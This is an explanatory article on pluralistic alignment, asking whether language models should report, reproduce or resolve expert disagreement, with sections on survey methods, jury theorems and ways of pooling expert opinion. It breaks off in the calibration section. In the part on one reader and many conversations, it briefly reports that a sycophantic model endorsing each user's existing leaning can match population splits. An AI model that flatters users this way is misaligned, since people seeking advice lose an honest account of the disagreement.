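# Should an AI model reproduce expert disagreement or give the consensus answer?

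## The question and the ways a model can answer it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to questions. Experts disagree on many of the questions people ask it. The model can leave out the disagreement, report it, or reproduce it by giving different answers in different conversations. Most research on this choice belongs to pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values and views differ.

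In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) presented 25 physicians in the United States with this case. A girl born at 25 weeks of pregnancy is still on a ventilator two days after birth. Ultrasound shows severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive with intensive care, possibly with grave and lasting disability, but nobody can tell this early how grave. Today her doctors must either place a new central line and continue ventilation under constant sedation, or remove her breathing tube and give comfort care. Her parents want to continue all life-sustaining treatment. Several clinicians worry that the procedures have become disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law allow either course.

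Suppose that 14 of the 25 physicians would continue and 11 would extubate. (The split is an illustration, not the panel's real vote.) The expert distribution, meaning the shares of a named group of experts who hold each answer, is then 56% to 44%. A model could do four things with the question:

1. It could recommend one option, say continuing, and do so every time.
2. It could describe both options with the reasons for each, and add that physicians divide almost evenly, with slightly more in favour of continuing.
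3. It could state percentages: about 56% of physicians would continue and 44% would extubate.
4. It could recommend continuing in 56% of conversations and extubation in the other 44%, each time as its only advice.

The last of these may look odd, since most software returns the same output for the same input. Language models usually do not.

### How one question gets different answers

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

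$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is called sampling. The number $T$ is the temperature, which the model's operator can usually set. At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are used unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more equal.

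Suppose the reply to the newborn case depended on a single word, "continue" with probability 0.56 or "extubate" with probability 0.44. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "continue" to about 0.62, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to about 0.92. At zero, a common setting, the program picks "continue" every time, so a model whose probabilities match the panel's perfectly can behave exactly like one that always recommends continuing.

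The answer in a real reply seldom depends on one word. Thousands of different texts express the advice to continue, and the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities. The output distribution is the set of these sums, one for each possible answer to the question. Nobody can add up every possible text, so researchers ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, which gives the sampled distribution. They have to count replies with the same recommendation together, even when every sentence is worded differently.

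A model's stated distribution is the set of percentages it gives when asked how opinion divides, which is different from how often it gives each answer itself. A model may correctly state that physicians split 56 to 44 and still recommend continuing 100 times out of 100 when a parent asks for advice. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore warn against treating stated percentages, sampled answers and first-token probabilities as interchangeable.

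Two stages of training shape a model's output distribution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which pushes it to give each continuation the probability with which it follows similar passages. In preference tuning, people or other models choose the better of two responses, and further training moves the model towards the kind they choose, which tends to narrow the spread of its answers. In the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) described the pretraining objective as "exactly" the learning of a distribution. But that distribution comes from whoever wrote the text, and there is no particular reason why it should match the spread of answers from 25 physicians.

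### The modal answer and the consensus answer

A model that gives a single recommendation needs a rule for choosing it. One natural rule is to give the modal answer, the one that more experts hold than any other. In the newborn case, the modal answer is to continue, which a narrow majority of the panel supports.

When a question has more than two options, the modal answer may not have a majority. Suppose that 40% of surgeons would treat a condition with drugs alone, 35% would operate at once, and 25% would operate after a course of drugs. Drugs alone is the modal answer, but the other 60% of surgeons agree that the patient needs an operation. If the questionnaire had offered only "operate" and "do not operate", the modal answer would have been "operate". The modal answer therefore depends partly on how the options are divided, which is easy to miss when a benchmark gives the model a fixed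 list.

A consensus answer is one that the great majority of the relevant experts accept. No exact threshold separates a consensus from a majority, but neither 40% nor 56% is plausibly enough. If only a minority of surgeons recommend drugs alone, a model that writes "surgeons recommend drugs alone" presents their view as the consensus, and a reader who does not know the field cannot tell.

### Three kinds of pluralism

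*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposed roadmap for the field, supplies most of the vocabulary for the alternatives. It distinguishes two kinds of answer. A *correct* answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. A *reasonable* answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that "significant swaths" of the population agree with. Developers may further restrict what counts as reasonable, for example for safety. By these definitions, the newborn case has no correct answer and two reasonable ones.

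A response meets the standard of Overton pluralism if it sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Describing both options to the parents meets this standard, but recommending only one does not. The definition does not weight views by how many people hold them, so a panel that split 20 to 5 would call for the same reply as one that split 14 to 11, as long as five physicians in 25 count as a significant part. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance, in which a weak position gets the same standing as a strong one. They suggest also presenting the support or certainty behind each answer, though they thought the models of 2024 did this poorly. The second form of answer in the list above includes this information.

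Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective it is told to take. For example, it should probably recommend continuing if told to reason as a clinician who gives the parents' wishes the most weight, and extubation if told to put avoiding suffering first. The perspective can also be that of a population, but then the instruction may not settle the answer, because members of the population disagree. Telling the model to answer as an American physician would does not resolve the split between the 14 and the 11. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and a broadly defined perspective encourages stereotypes of the people it is supposed to represent.

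Distributional pluralism is the property that a model gives each answer as often as a named population does. If $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $M$ the model and $G$ the population, the condition is

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer } y.$$

This is the 56–44 lottery. Read strictly, the condition excludes a model that always states the percentages, because that model gives the same answer every time.

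Sorensen and colleagues admit several difficulties with matching a population. The model would repeat common opinions often, including harmful ones. If 30% of doctors would prescribe an antibiotic for a common cold, a model that matched them would give that bad advice in three conversations out of ten. Limiting the match to reasonable answers might help, but someone would have to decide which answers are reasonable. Someone must also choose the population. For the newborn, it could be all physicians, only specialists in newborn care, or a group that includes nurses and parents who have faced the same decision, and the shares holding each opinion could differ between these groups. For a general-purpose chatbot, the right population is not obvious, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the shares.

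Sorensen and colleagues assign Overton pluralism to advice. Their examples for distributional pluralism are simulating societies, piloting surveys, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact, and they note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. None of these examples involves advising someone, such as a parent asking what to do, so the definition of distributional pluralism does not by itself justify varying medical advice in proportion to expert opinion.

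Surveys from 2026 keep the three kinds of pluralism but adjust them. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers need only roughly match the population's. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, illustrate distributional pluralism with a proposal to cut immigration: if 80% of the population opposes it, the model should answer "No" 80% of the time. Their formal definition covers only reasonable answers, a restriction that Sorensen and colleagues had suggested for dealing with harmful opinions.

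They also define "reasonable" more narrowly, as what a majority of the population would agree on. If that means the answer most people would give, extubation is not a reasonable answer in the newborn case, and the surgeons' question has no reasonable answers. Perhaps they mean an answer most people would accept as defensible. That reading works better, but it requires a different survey, because a physician who would continue treatment may well consider extubation defensible too.

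The most useful change seems to be Wu and Bodhwani's, which separates what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgments define success. Anyone who claims a model is pluralistic then has to specify both. The judgments might come from a whole population, a country, or a subgroup such as an age band, and a model can match them at one level but not at another. In their example, two groups of equal size favour an option at 80% and 20%, and a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split.

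In their review, they sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism studied, counting some papers more than once. Of the resulting 38 entries, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism, the kind that Sorensen and colleagues thought best suited to advice. These counts describe the papers they selected, not the whole field.

### One reader and many conversations

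Discussions of pluralism often confuse what a model should tell one reader with how its answers should vary across many conversations. Suppose a thousand families in the position of the newborn's parents consult the same model. If its recommendations split in the same proportions as the panel's, it advises about 560 families to continue and about 440 to extubate, but no family learns that physicians disagree. If it instead describes both options to everyone, every family learns of the disagreement, and all thousand replies are the same in substance. Measured only by how much its answers vary, this model would look as uniform as one that always recommends continuing.

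A model can produce the right totals for a bad reason. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model which agrees with whoever is talking to it will reproduce the spread of opinion among its users. If 560 of the families already lean towards continuing and the model endorses each family's leaning, its answers will split 56–44, but every family will have heard its own view repeated. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that the interface can also flatten a model's varied outputs into a single voice before they reach the user. More generally, Wu and Bodhwani note that matching the population does not guarantee an appropriate response for any particular person.

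A defensible reply to one family also doesn't settle how a model should answer all thousand. Recommending continued treatment is defensible, and 14 of the 25 physicians would do so. But a family that consulted two of the 25 at random would hear conflicting recommendations about half the time. If a model always recommended continuing, all thousand families would get the same advice, even if they asked again.

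## Finding out how far experts disagree, and why

The 14–11 split among physicians is an invented example. To measure a real split, a researcher has to decide who counts as an expert, how to select a panel, how to word the question, what to do with people who decline to answer, and how to report the uncertainty. Each decision can change the reported share of experts giving each answer, and sometimes which answer is most common.

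In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, for example, academic philosophers answered up to 100 questions about their views. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks more than 80 economists whether they agree with short statements about policy, through its US Economic Experts Panel and a European counterpart. These were formerly called the IGM panels.

### Choosing the experts

The PhilPapers organisers tried to survey a whole profession. In six mainly English-speaking countries, they included all regular faculty in philosophy departments that award a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. Elsewhere they included only philosophers who had published in English. They invited all 7,685 people who qualified, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey.

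The Clark Center hand-picks a small panel of economists. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed answers to the US panel's first 80 questions. At that time the top seven economics departments had equal numbers of seats, and the members differed in age, sex and political persuasion. Such a panel may represent leading departments well, but no formula can show how far its answers differ from those of economists in general.

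Counting only specialists can reverse a result. Among philosophers of religion who picked a side, 78% favoured theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to enter the field, or studying it may change people's minds, and the survey does not show how much each contributes. Specialism mattered much less among the economists. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists in a topic rejected the panel's majority view about as often as everyone else. Specialists were about 3 percentage points less likely to answer "uncertain", after adjusting for differences between questions.

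People who reply to a survey may also differ from those who don't. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about 1.5 times as large among PhilPapers respondents as among the people invited, and women were underrepresented. Reweighting the answers for specialism and gender changed most results by less than 3 percentage points, but it lowered the share who thought true contradictions impossible from 54% to 45%.

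Letting respondents choose extra questions caused a subtler problem. Each respondent had to answer a random selection of the 60 more specialised questions and could choose to answer the rest. When asked whether they would choose immortality, everyone who answered favoured "yes" by 43% to 40%, but the philosophers who were required to answer favoured "no" by 44% to 37%.

### Wording and abstentions

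The Clark Center usually sends panelists a draft of each statement so they can point out unclear wording before the vote. Since September 2022 it has also used only two words to describe the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. "Measurable" means that the direction is clear, though experts might differ on whether the effect is substantial. An economist who expects a tax to raise prices slightly can therefore agree that the effect is measurable but disagree that it is substantial.

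Some experts decline to choose a side, for different reasons. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Ever wish you could commission a quick poll of economic experts* explained when the economists' panel began that "uncertain" means the panelist knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" means the panelist does not feel qualified to judge. An "uncertain" answer is therefore an expert view that belongs in the expert distribution, while "no opinion" is an abstention. Gordon and Dahl merged the two because both showed similar patterns in their data, which is reasonable for their purpose but loses this distinction.

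Leaving out abstentions can make a view look more popular than it is. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when somebody has already predicted the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. Among philosophers who gave a view, 39% would take two boxes and 31% would take one. The figures drop to 23% and 19% when they include the many respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

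The Clark Center publishes both unweighted and weighted results. According to its *Methodology*, the denominator for the unweighted percentages includes panelists who did not answer. The weighted percentages leave them out and weight each answer by the panelist's stated confidence, from 1 to 10. If 16 of 40 panelists agree with confidence 8, 14 disagree with confidence 4, and 10 do not answer, the unweighted result is 40% agreement and the weighted result is 70%. Anyone who compares a model with "what economists think" has to say which result they are using.

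### How large a panel has to be

Even a perfectly random panel gives only an estimate. If a share $p$ of $n$ panelists choose an answer, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in that share, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 14 physicians out of 25, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 / 25} \approx 0.099$, or about 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 37% to 75%, so the majority of all physicians could be on either side. If all physicians were evenly divided, a random panel of 25 would still split 14–11 or more unevenly about 69% of the time.

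How many experts would it take to tell a 55/45 split from a 70/30 split? A common convention accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and asks for an 80% chance of finding one that is. If the true share is 70%, the number needed to rule out 55% is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45} + 0.84\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}}{0.70 - 0.55}\right)^2 \approx 83$$

Comparing two separate panels, such as surgeons and cardiologists, takes about 163 people in each. If 55% of all experts hold a view, it takes a sample of nearly 800 to show that it is the majority view.

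These figures apply only when the experts come from a much larger group. If only 100 qualified specialists exist, a panel of 25 includes a quarter of them, and the standard error falls to 8.6 points.

Surveying more people does not correct a biased sample, however. With 1,785 respondents, the standard error of a PhilPapers percentage is at most 1.2 points, but three-quarters of the invited philosophers did not complete the survey. The small standard error can give false confidence because it does not account for their views.

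### Four causes of disagreement

Two panels can split 14–11 for different reasons, and each reason has its own test. The experts may have different evidence, hold different values, or understand the question differently, and some may have answered carelessly.

Experts may disagree because they have seen different evidence. Giving them all the same evidence and asking again would test this. If their answers converge, the difference in evidence explained at least part of the disagreement. In May 2012 the Clark Center's panel considered whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly stimulate US exports of goods. The economists split almost equally among agreeing, disagreeing, and being uncertain or having no opinion. Gordon and Dahl note that the academic literature on fracking was small. Across the 80 questions they studied, panelists were 25 points less likely to be uncertain when a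 question had a large literature than when it had none, and 8 points less likely to reject the majority view. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because Gordon and Dahl compared different questions and judged the size of each literature themselves.

Sharing evidence doesn't always resolve disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) mentions an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and barely converged. The experts may have drawn different causal conclusions from the same facts, or wanted different things.

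Asking about each premise separately tests whether experts disagree because their values differ. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. In one comparison, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute figures from Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion service Replika, showing that users became less lonely. He questioned whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the good that the figures are supposed to measure, which more data on loneliness would not settle.

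Many disagreements involve both facts and values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands and whether displaced workers will recover without new policy, and evidence could in principle settle both questions. They also disagree about how much disruption a beneficial transition justifies, which is a value judgment that evidence can't settle. Anyone writing a questionnaire has to ask for such judgments explicitly, because the podcast guests left 43% of their value premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones.

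**The question may be ambiguous.** If experts disagree less when the question is reworded, some of them were answering different questions. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI and jobs, and found that one person could consistently hold both in 63% of the 2,358 pairs. Someone counting optimists and pessimists would have recorded all of these pairs as disagreements.

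Disagreement can also show where the wording of labelling rules needs revising. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models use an early draft of two experts' rules to label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled cases on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the rules accordingly. With the new rules, models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with the rules that the two experts had revised by hand over six months. The gain was in the models' labels, so it doesn't show whether human experts would also agree more under the new rules.

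**Error or inconsistency.** The test is to ask the same expert the same question twice, far enough apart that they don't just remember their first answer. Suppose the 25 physicians see the newborn case again after a few months. If they all have settled views, all 25 repeat their answers. If every one of them is equally torn and recommends continuing with probability 0.56 each time, only about 51% do ($0.56^2 + 0.44^2$). The first round could look identical in both cases. If a share $r$ of the panel repeat their answers, the part of the variance that comes from stable differences between physicians is

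$$1 - \frac{1-r}{2p(1-p)}$$

With 20 of 25 repeating, this comes to 59%, and the other 41% is inconsistency. (A panel this small gives only a rough estimate of $r$, too.)

The PhilPapers survey contains a real case, although it compares different people instead of asking the same ones twice. One question was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Another was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% of those who saw the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with only 67% of those who saw the footbridge question first. Such strong order effects seem to be rare, since the organisers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant effect.

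### What economists disagree about when they forecast the effects of AI

Economists' forecasts of growth under AI depend both on how capable they expect AI to become and on how they expect it to affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate the two. The final sample included 69 economists, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Each economist gave the probability of each scenario and forecast US economic growth overall and under each one. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave a low and a high figure to express their uncertainty.

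The analysis rests on the law of total variance. If $Y$ is growth and $S$ is the scenario, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

The first term is the spread that remains when the scenario is known. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Karger and colleagues then divided each term into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed and the differences between economists. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

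| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for only about 16% of the total variance in their growth forecasts, and nearly all of it concerns how a given level of AI would affect growth. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will progress. Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for much more of the variance. The median forecast was 2.5% a year, but even if every economist had given that figure, a model that stated it as settled would have hidden how uncertain they were.

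The split depends on how the economists read the scenarios. Each scenario bundles progress in research, coding, robotics and other areas, so two economists could picture different AI systems under the label "rapid". Some of the 16.1% would then be disagreement about AI after all. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because economists who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower in robotics. The researchers also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the fitted probabilities contradicted each other. The contradictions could come from inconsistent beliefs or from poorly fitting curves.

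The same survey suggests that people with similar forecasts can still disagree widely about policy. Economists and the general public differed only modestly in their forecasts for growth and employment, but 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

Developers often ask several people to label each item in a dataset and keep only the majority label. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that this can throw away the judgments of the people who know most. With hate speech, for example, the minority may be the annotators who understand a dialect or have experienced the abuse. They cite models that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic and missed homophobic ones. They also argue that disagreement is useful on complex factual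 questions, where it can reveal evidence and assumptions that the majority overlooked.

Much expert disagreement may be noise, because people misread questions, guess and click the wrong option. A model that learns from all their answers will learn the mistakes too. Gordon and Dahl tested an extreme version of this idea, in which all panelists answer each question at random with the same probabilities, and the data ruled it out ($p < 0.001$). But they found no rival schools of thought. Economists from the same department or doctoral programme were no more likely to agree with each other than with other economists. The clearest personal difference was that men were about 8 percentage points less likely than women to answer "uncertain", which may reflect their willingness to commit themselves more than their views on economics.

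Asking each expert twice can remove disagreement that comes from inconsistency in their own answers. The differences that remain are stable but may not be informative, so someone still has to judge whether they bear on the question.

Fazelpour and Fleisher object to a development process only when it *unjustifiably* excludes or weakens *relevant* disagreement. Under their framework, developers should ask before a task begins whether disagreement could improve the result and whose perspectives would help. During the task, they should decide how participants communicate and how much delay and friction to accept. Afterwards, they should decide how to record the disagreement and what to learn from it.

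In the newborn case, this would plausibly justify discarding an answer from a physician who had misread the baby's age, but not discarding five considered answers because 20 colleagues disagreed. Keeping every vote would still not be enough if all 25 physicians came from one hospital with a strong institutional view, because other views would already be missing before the vote.

### When authorities conflict

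Polling experts is the wrong method for some questions. Cape Plaka, for example, is in Crimea, which both Ukraine and Russia claim. A survey might find that 80% of geographers assign it to Ukraine, but that figure would not describe the dispute. A useful reference would list which authorities make which claim, and on what basis.

It also has to separate real disputes from bad data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes an audit of 557 questions built from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Some entries were wrong, such as one that still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos after the company moved to San Jose in 2019. Some questions were ambiguous, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could refer to several places and institutions. Others were about politically contested places, including Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands and Cape Plaka, but Wikidata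 gave a single answer for each. Roku's address needs correcting and the Putnam question needs rewording, but only the contested cases call for an answer that reports more than one claim.

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata and found that none of the four language models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes. Turning on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, hurt more than it helped.

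## What a split among experts says about the truth

When 60 of 100 experts answer "yes" to a factual question, the chance that "yes" is true depends not only on the size of the majority but also on how often these experts are right and how much evidence and training they share, so it need not be 60%. The same 60–40 split can justify near-certainty that the majority is right, a slight lean toward its answer, or a preference for the minority's answer.

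### From votes to odds

Suppose each of the 100 experts judges independently and has a 60% chance of being right, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Suppose also that the two answers were equally likely before the vote, so the odds (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") start at 1 to 1.

An expert votes "yes" 60% of the time if the true answer is yes, and 40% of the time if it is no. Each "yes" vote therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" vote divides them by 1.5. The 40 "no" votes cancel 40 of the "yes" votes, leaving 20:

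$$1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

The odds are about 3,300 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. Anyone who read the share as a probability would badly understate the case for "yes".

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the general formula from Bayes's theorem. If $h$ experts vote for an answer and $k$ vote against it, each expert is right with probability $p$, and the answer had probability $r$ beforehand, then

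$$\text{odds} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

The votes affect the odds that the majority is right only through the margin, $h-k$. A 507–493 vote is better evidence than a unanimous vote of 12, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. With $p = 0.6$ and even starting odds, the odds that the majority is right are about 290 to 1 for the large panel and 130 to 1 for the small one.

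If 1,000 independent experts each had a 60% chance of being right, about 600 of them would vote for the correct answer, and a 507–493 split would almost never happen. Someone who saw such a split should doubt the 60% figure before trusting the majority. In a large independent panel, the majority's share will be close to $p$, the chance that each expert is right, so it mostly reflects how hard the question is for a single expert.

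### How the assumptions fail

The assumption of even starting odds matters a great deal for surprising claims. If "yes" had only a 1 in 1,000 chance before the vote, the same 60–40 split brings the odds to 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. List calculates that the majority would need a margin of at least 29 votes to make such a claim 99% probable.

The experts may also be wrong more often than right. If $p$ is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the odds are 3,300 to 1 *against* the majority. Even good experts can be this unreliable when the available evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives another case, in which a climate panel judges whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if they will, the evidence will probably fit nearby figures just as well, so most panelists may reject the claim.

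A less obvious assumption is that experts are equally good at recognising a true claim and a false one. Suppose 80% of experts say "yes" when a claim is true, and 45% say "yes" when it is false. They are right more often than not in both cases. But 60 "yes" votes out of 100 are further from the 80 you would expect if the claim were true than from the 45 you would expect if it were false. The odds are

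$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.45}\right)^{60} \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.55}\right)^{40} \approx \frac{1}{380}$$

so the claim is almost certainly false, even though a clear majority endorses it.

Experts also differ in ability. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, while five agreeing votes from people who are right 60% of the time multiply them by only 7.6. A simple count gives the five votes five times the weight of the one.

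### When experts share evidence

The assumption that fails most often is that experts reach their judgments independently. Even if they vote by secret ballot and never speak to each other, they may have read the same papers and learned the same methods. If a widely used dataset contains an error, they will tend to make the same mistake.

Statisticians often summarise this dependence as an effective number of independent voices. If $n$ is the number of experts and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), then

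$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.09 between them, 100 experts provide about as much evidence as ten independent experts. If those ten split 6–4, the margin is 2, so the odds that the majority is right fall from 3,300 to 1 to just 2.25 to 1 ($1.5^2$), or a probability of about 69%.

A bigger panel barely helps. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, which is 11 here, so surveying 1,000 experts instead of 100 would add the equivalent of less than one independent expert. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for experts who estimate quantities.

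Correlations can be much higher than 0.09, at least among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. ("Right" here means agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so this test also used opinion as its standard of truth.)

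More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they count as about 1.4 independent votes. Polling several models is therefore a poor substitute for polling people who think differently. The experiment does not show how strongly human experts' errors correlate.

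Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how often the majority will be right, because the pattern of shared errors matters too. The 69% figure is exact if the 100 experts belong to ten schools of ten, each school always votes as a block, and six schools vote "yes". If instead 29 experts always copy one famous colleague and the other 70 judge independently, the average correlation is again about 0.09. But if those 30 are all among the 60 "yes" votes, "yes" has 31 independent opinions behind it and "no" has 40, so the odds favour "no" by 38 to 1. Someone who knew only the split and the average correlation could not tell which kind of panel had voted.

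Adding more experts cannot correct for misleading evidence. If the evidence that everyone relies on points the wrong way on 20% of questions, even an unlimited number of experts will get about 20% of them wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replace the classical conclusion that large crowds are infallible with a theorem that they are "fallible but better than small groups".

### Turning opinions into one probability

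Experts can give probabilities instead of votes, and there are several ways to combine them. The simplest is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average:

$$P = \sum_i w_i p_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Suppose five engineers estimate the probability that a dam will need major repairs within ten years. Three say 60% and two say 10%. The average is 40%, even though three of the five think repairs are more likely than not. A majority vote would not reflect how confident the other two are.

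The share of experts who vote "yes" is a linear pool, or an average of their probabilities, that treats every voter as certain. If the 100 independent experts instead gave probabilities that reflected their own reliability, the 60 "yes" voters would say 60% and the 40 "no" voters would say 40%. The average would be 52%, but the correct answer is 99.97%. An average can never exceed the highest probability any expert gives, even if each expert has separate evidence that points the same way.

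*Extremizing* corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%. One version averages the experts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor $a$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The average log-odds for the 100 experts are 0.081. Multiplying by $a = 1$ leaves the result at 52%. Using $a = 100$ gives odds of 3,300 to 1, the same as if all the experts were independent, and $a = 10$ gives 2.25 to 1. In this example, the right factor is the number of independent opinions. Forecasters rarely know that number, so they usually pick the factor that would have worked best on past questions. If the factor is too large and the experts share a mistake, the combined forecast will repeat the mistake with too much confidence.

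Another approach is to give more weight to experts who have done well before. In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert first answers test questions about quantities that the organisers already know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, such that the true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time. An accuracy score $A_i$ is the probability that an expert whose ranges were correct would miss these targets by at least as much through chance alone. An information score $I_i$ rewards narrow ranges. The weights are

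$$w_i \propto \begin{cases} A_i I_i & \text{if } A_i \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a minimum accuracy score, such as 0.05. Suppose an engineer answers 20 test questions and the true values fall evenly into the four intervals, five in each. Half of them are then outside the engineer's range, when only two should be. The accuracy score is about 0.0001, so this engineer gets no weight. If only two of the five engineers pass, one who said 60% with $A_i I_i = 0.2$ and one who said 10% with $A_i I_i = 0.6$, their weights are 25% and 75%, and the pooled probability is 22.5% instead of 40%.

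This method depends on test questions that require the same skill as the real question. Such questions are easier to find for next year's river levels than for the long-run effects of a new technology.

The "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) needs no record of past performance, and it can overrule the majority. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. If $v_k$ is the share who choose answer $k$ and $\bar{m}_k$ is the average prediction of that share, the method selects the answer with the largest surprise:

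$$k^* = \arg\max_k \,(v_k - \bar{m}_k)$$

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the surprisingly popular method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The majority often says yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who know about Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect others to make the mistake, so the average prediction for "yes" might be 75%. "No" is then more popular than people predicted (35% rather than 25%), so the method selects it.

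The method also gets the right answer for the experts who say "yes" to 80% of true claims and 45% of false ones. If they know these rates and start from even odds, the "yes" voters expect 67% of their colleagues to say "yes", and the "no" voters expect 54%. With 60 "yes" votes, the average prediction is 62%, slightly above the actual 60%, so the method selects "no". But small errors in the experts' predictions could easily erase this two-point gap.

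According to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), Prelec and colleagues showed how the method can find the truth when there are two possible answers, and in some other special cases. The method gives an answer rather than a probability. It fails if the informed minority doesn't realise it is a minority, and it can't be used on a survey that recorded only votes.

### Calibration and scoring rules

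A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure for a model is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the model's answers into $M$ groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct, and average the gaps:

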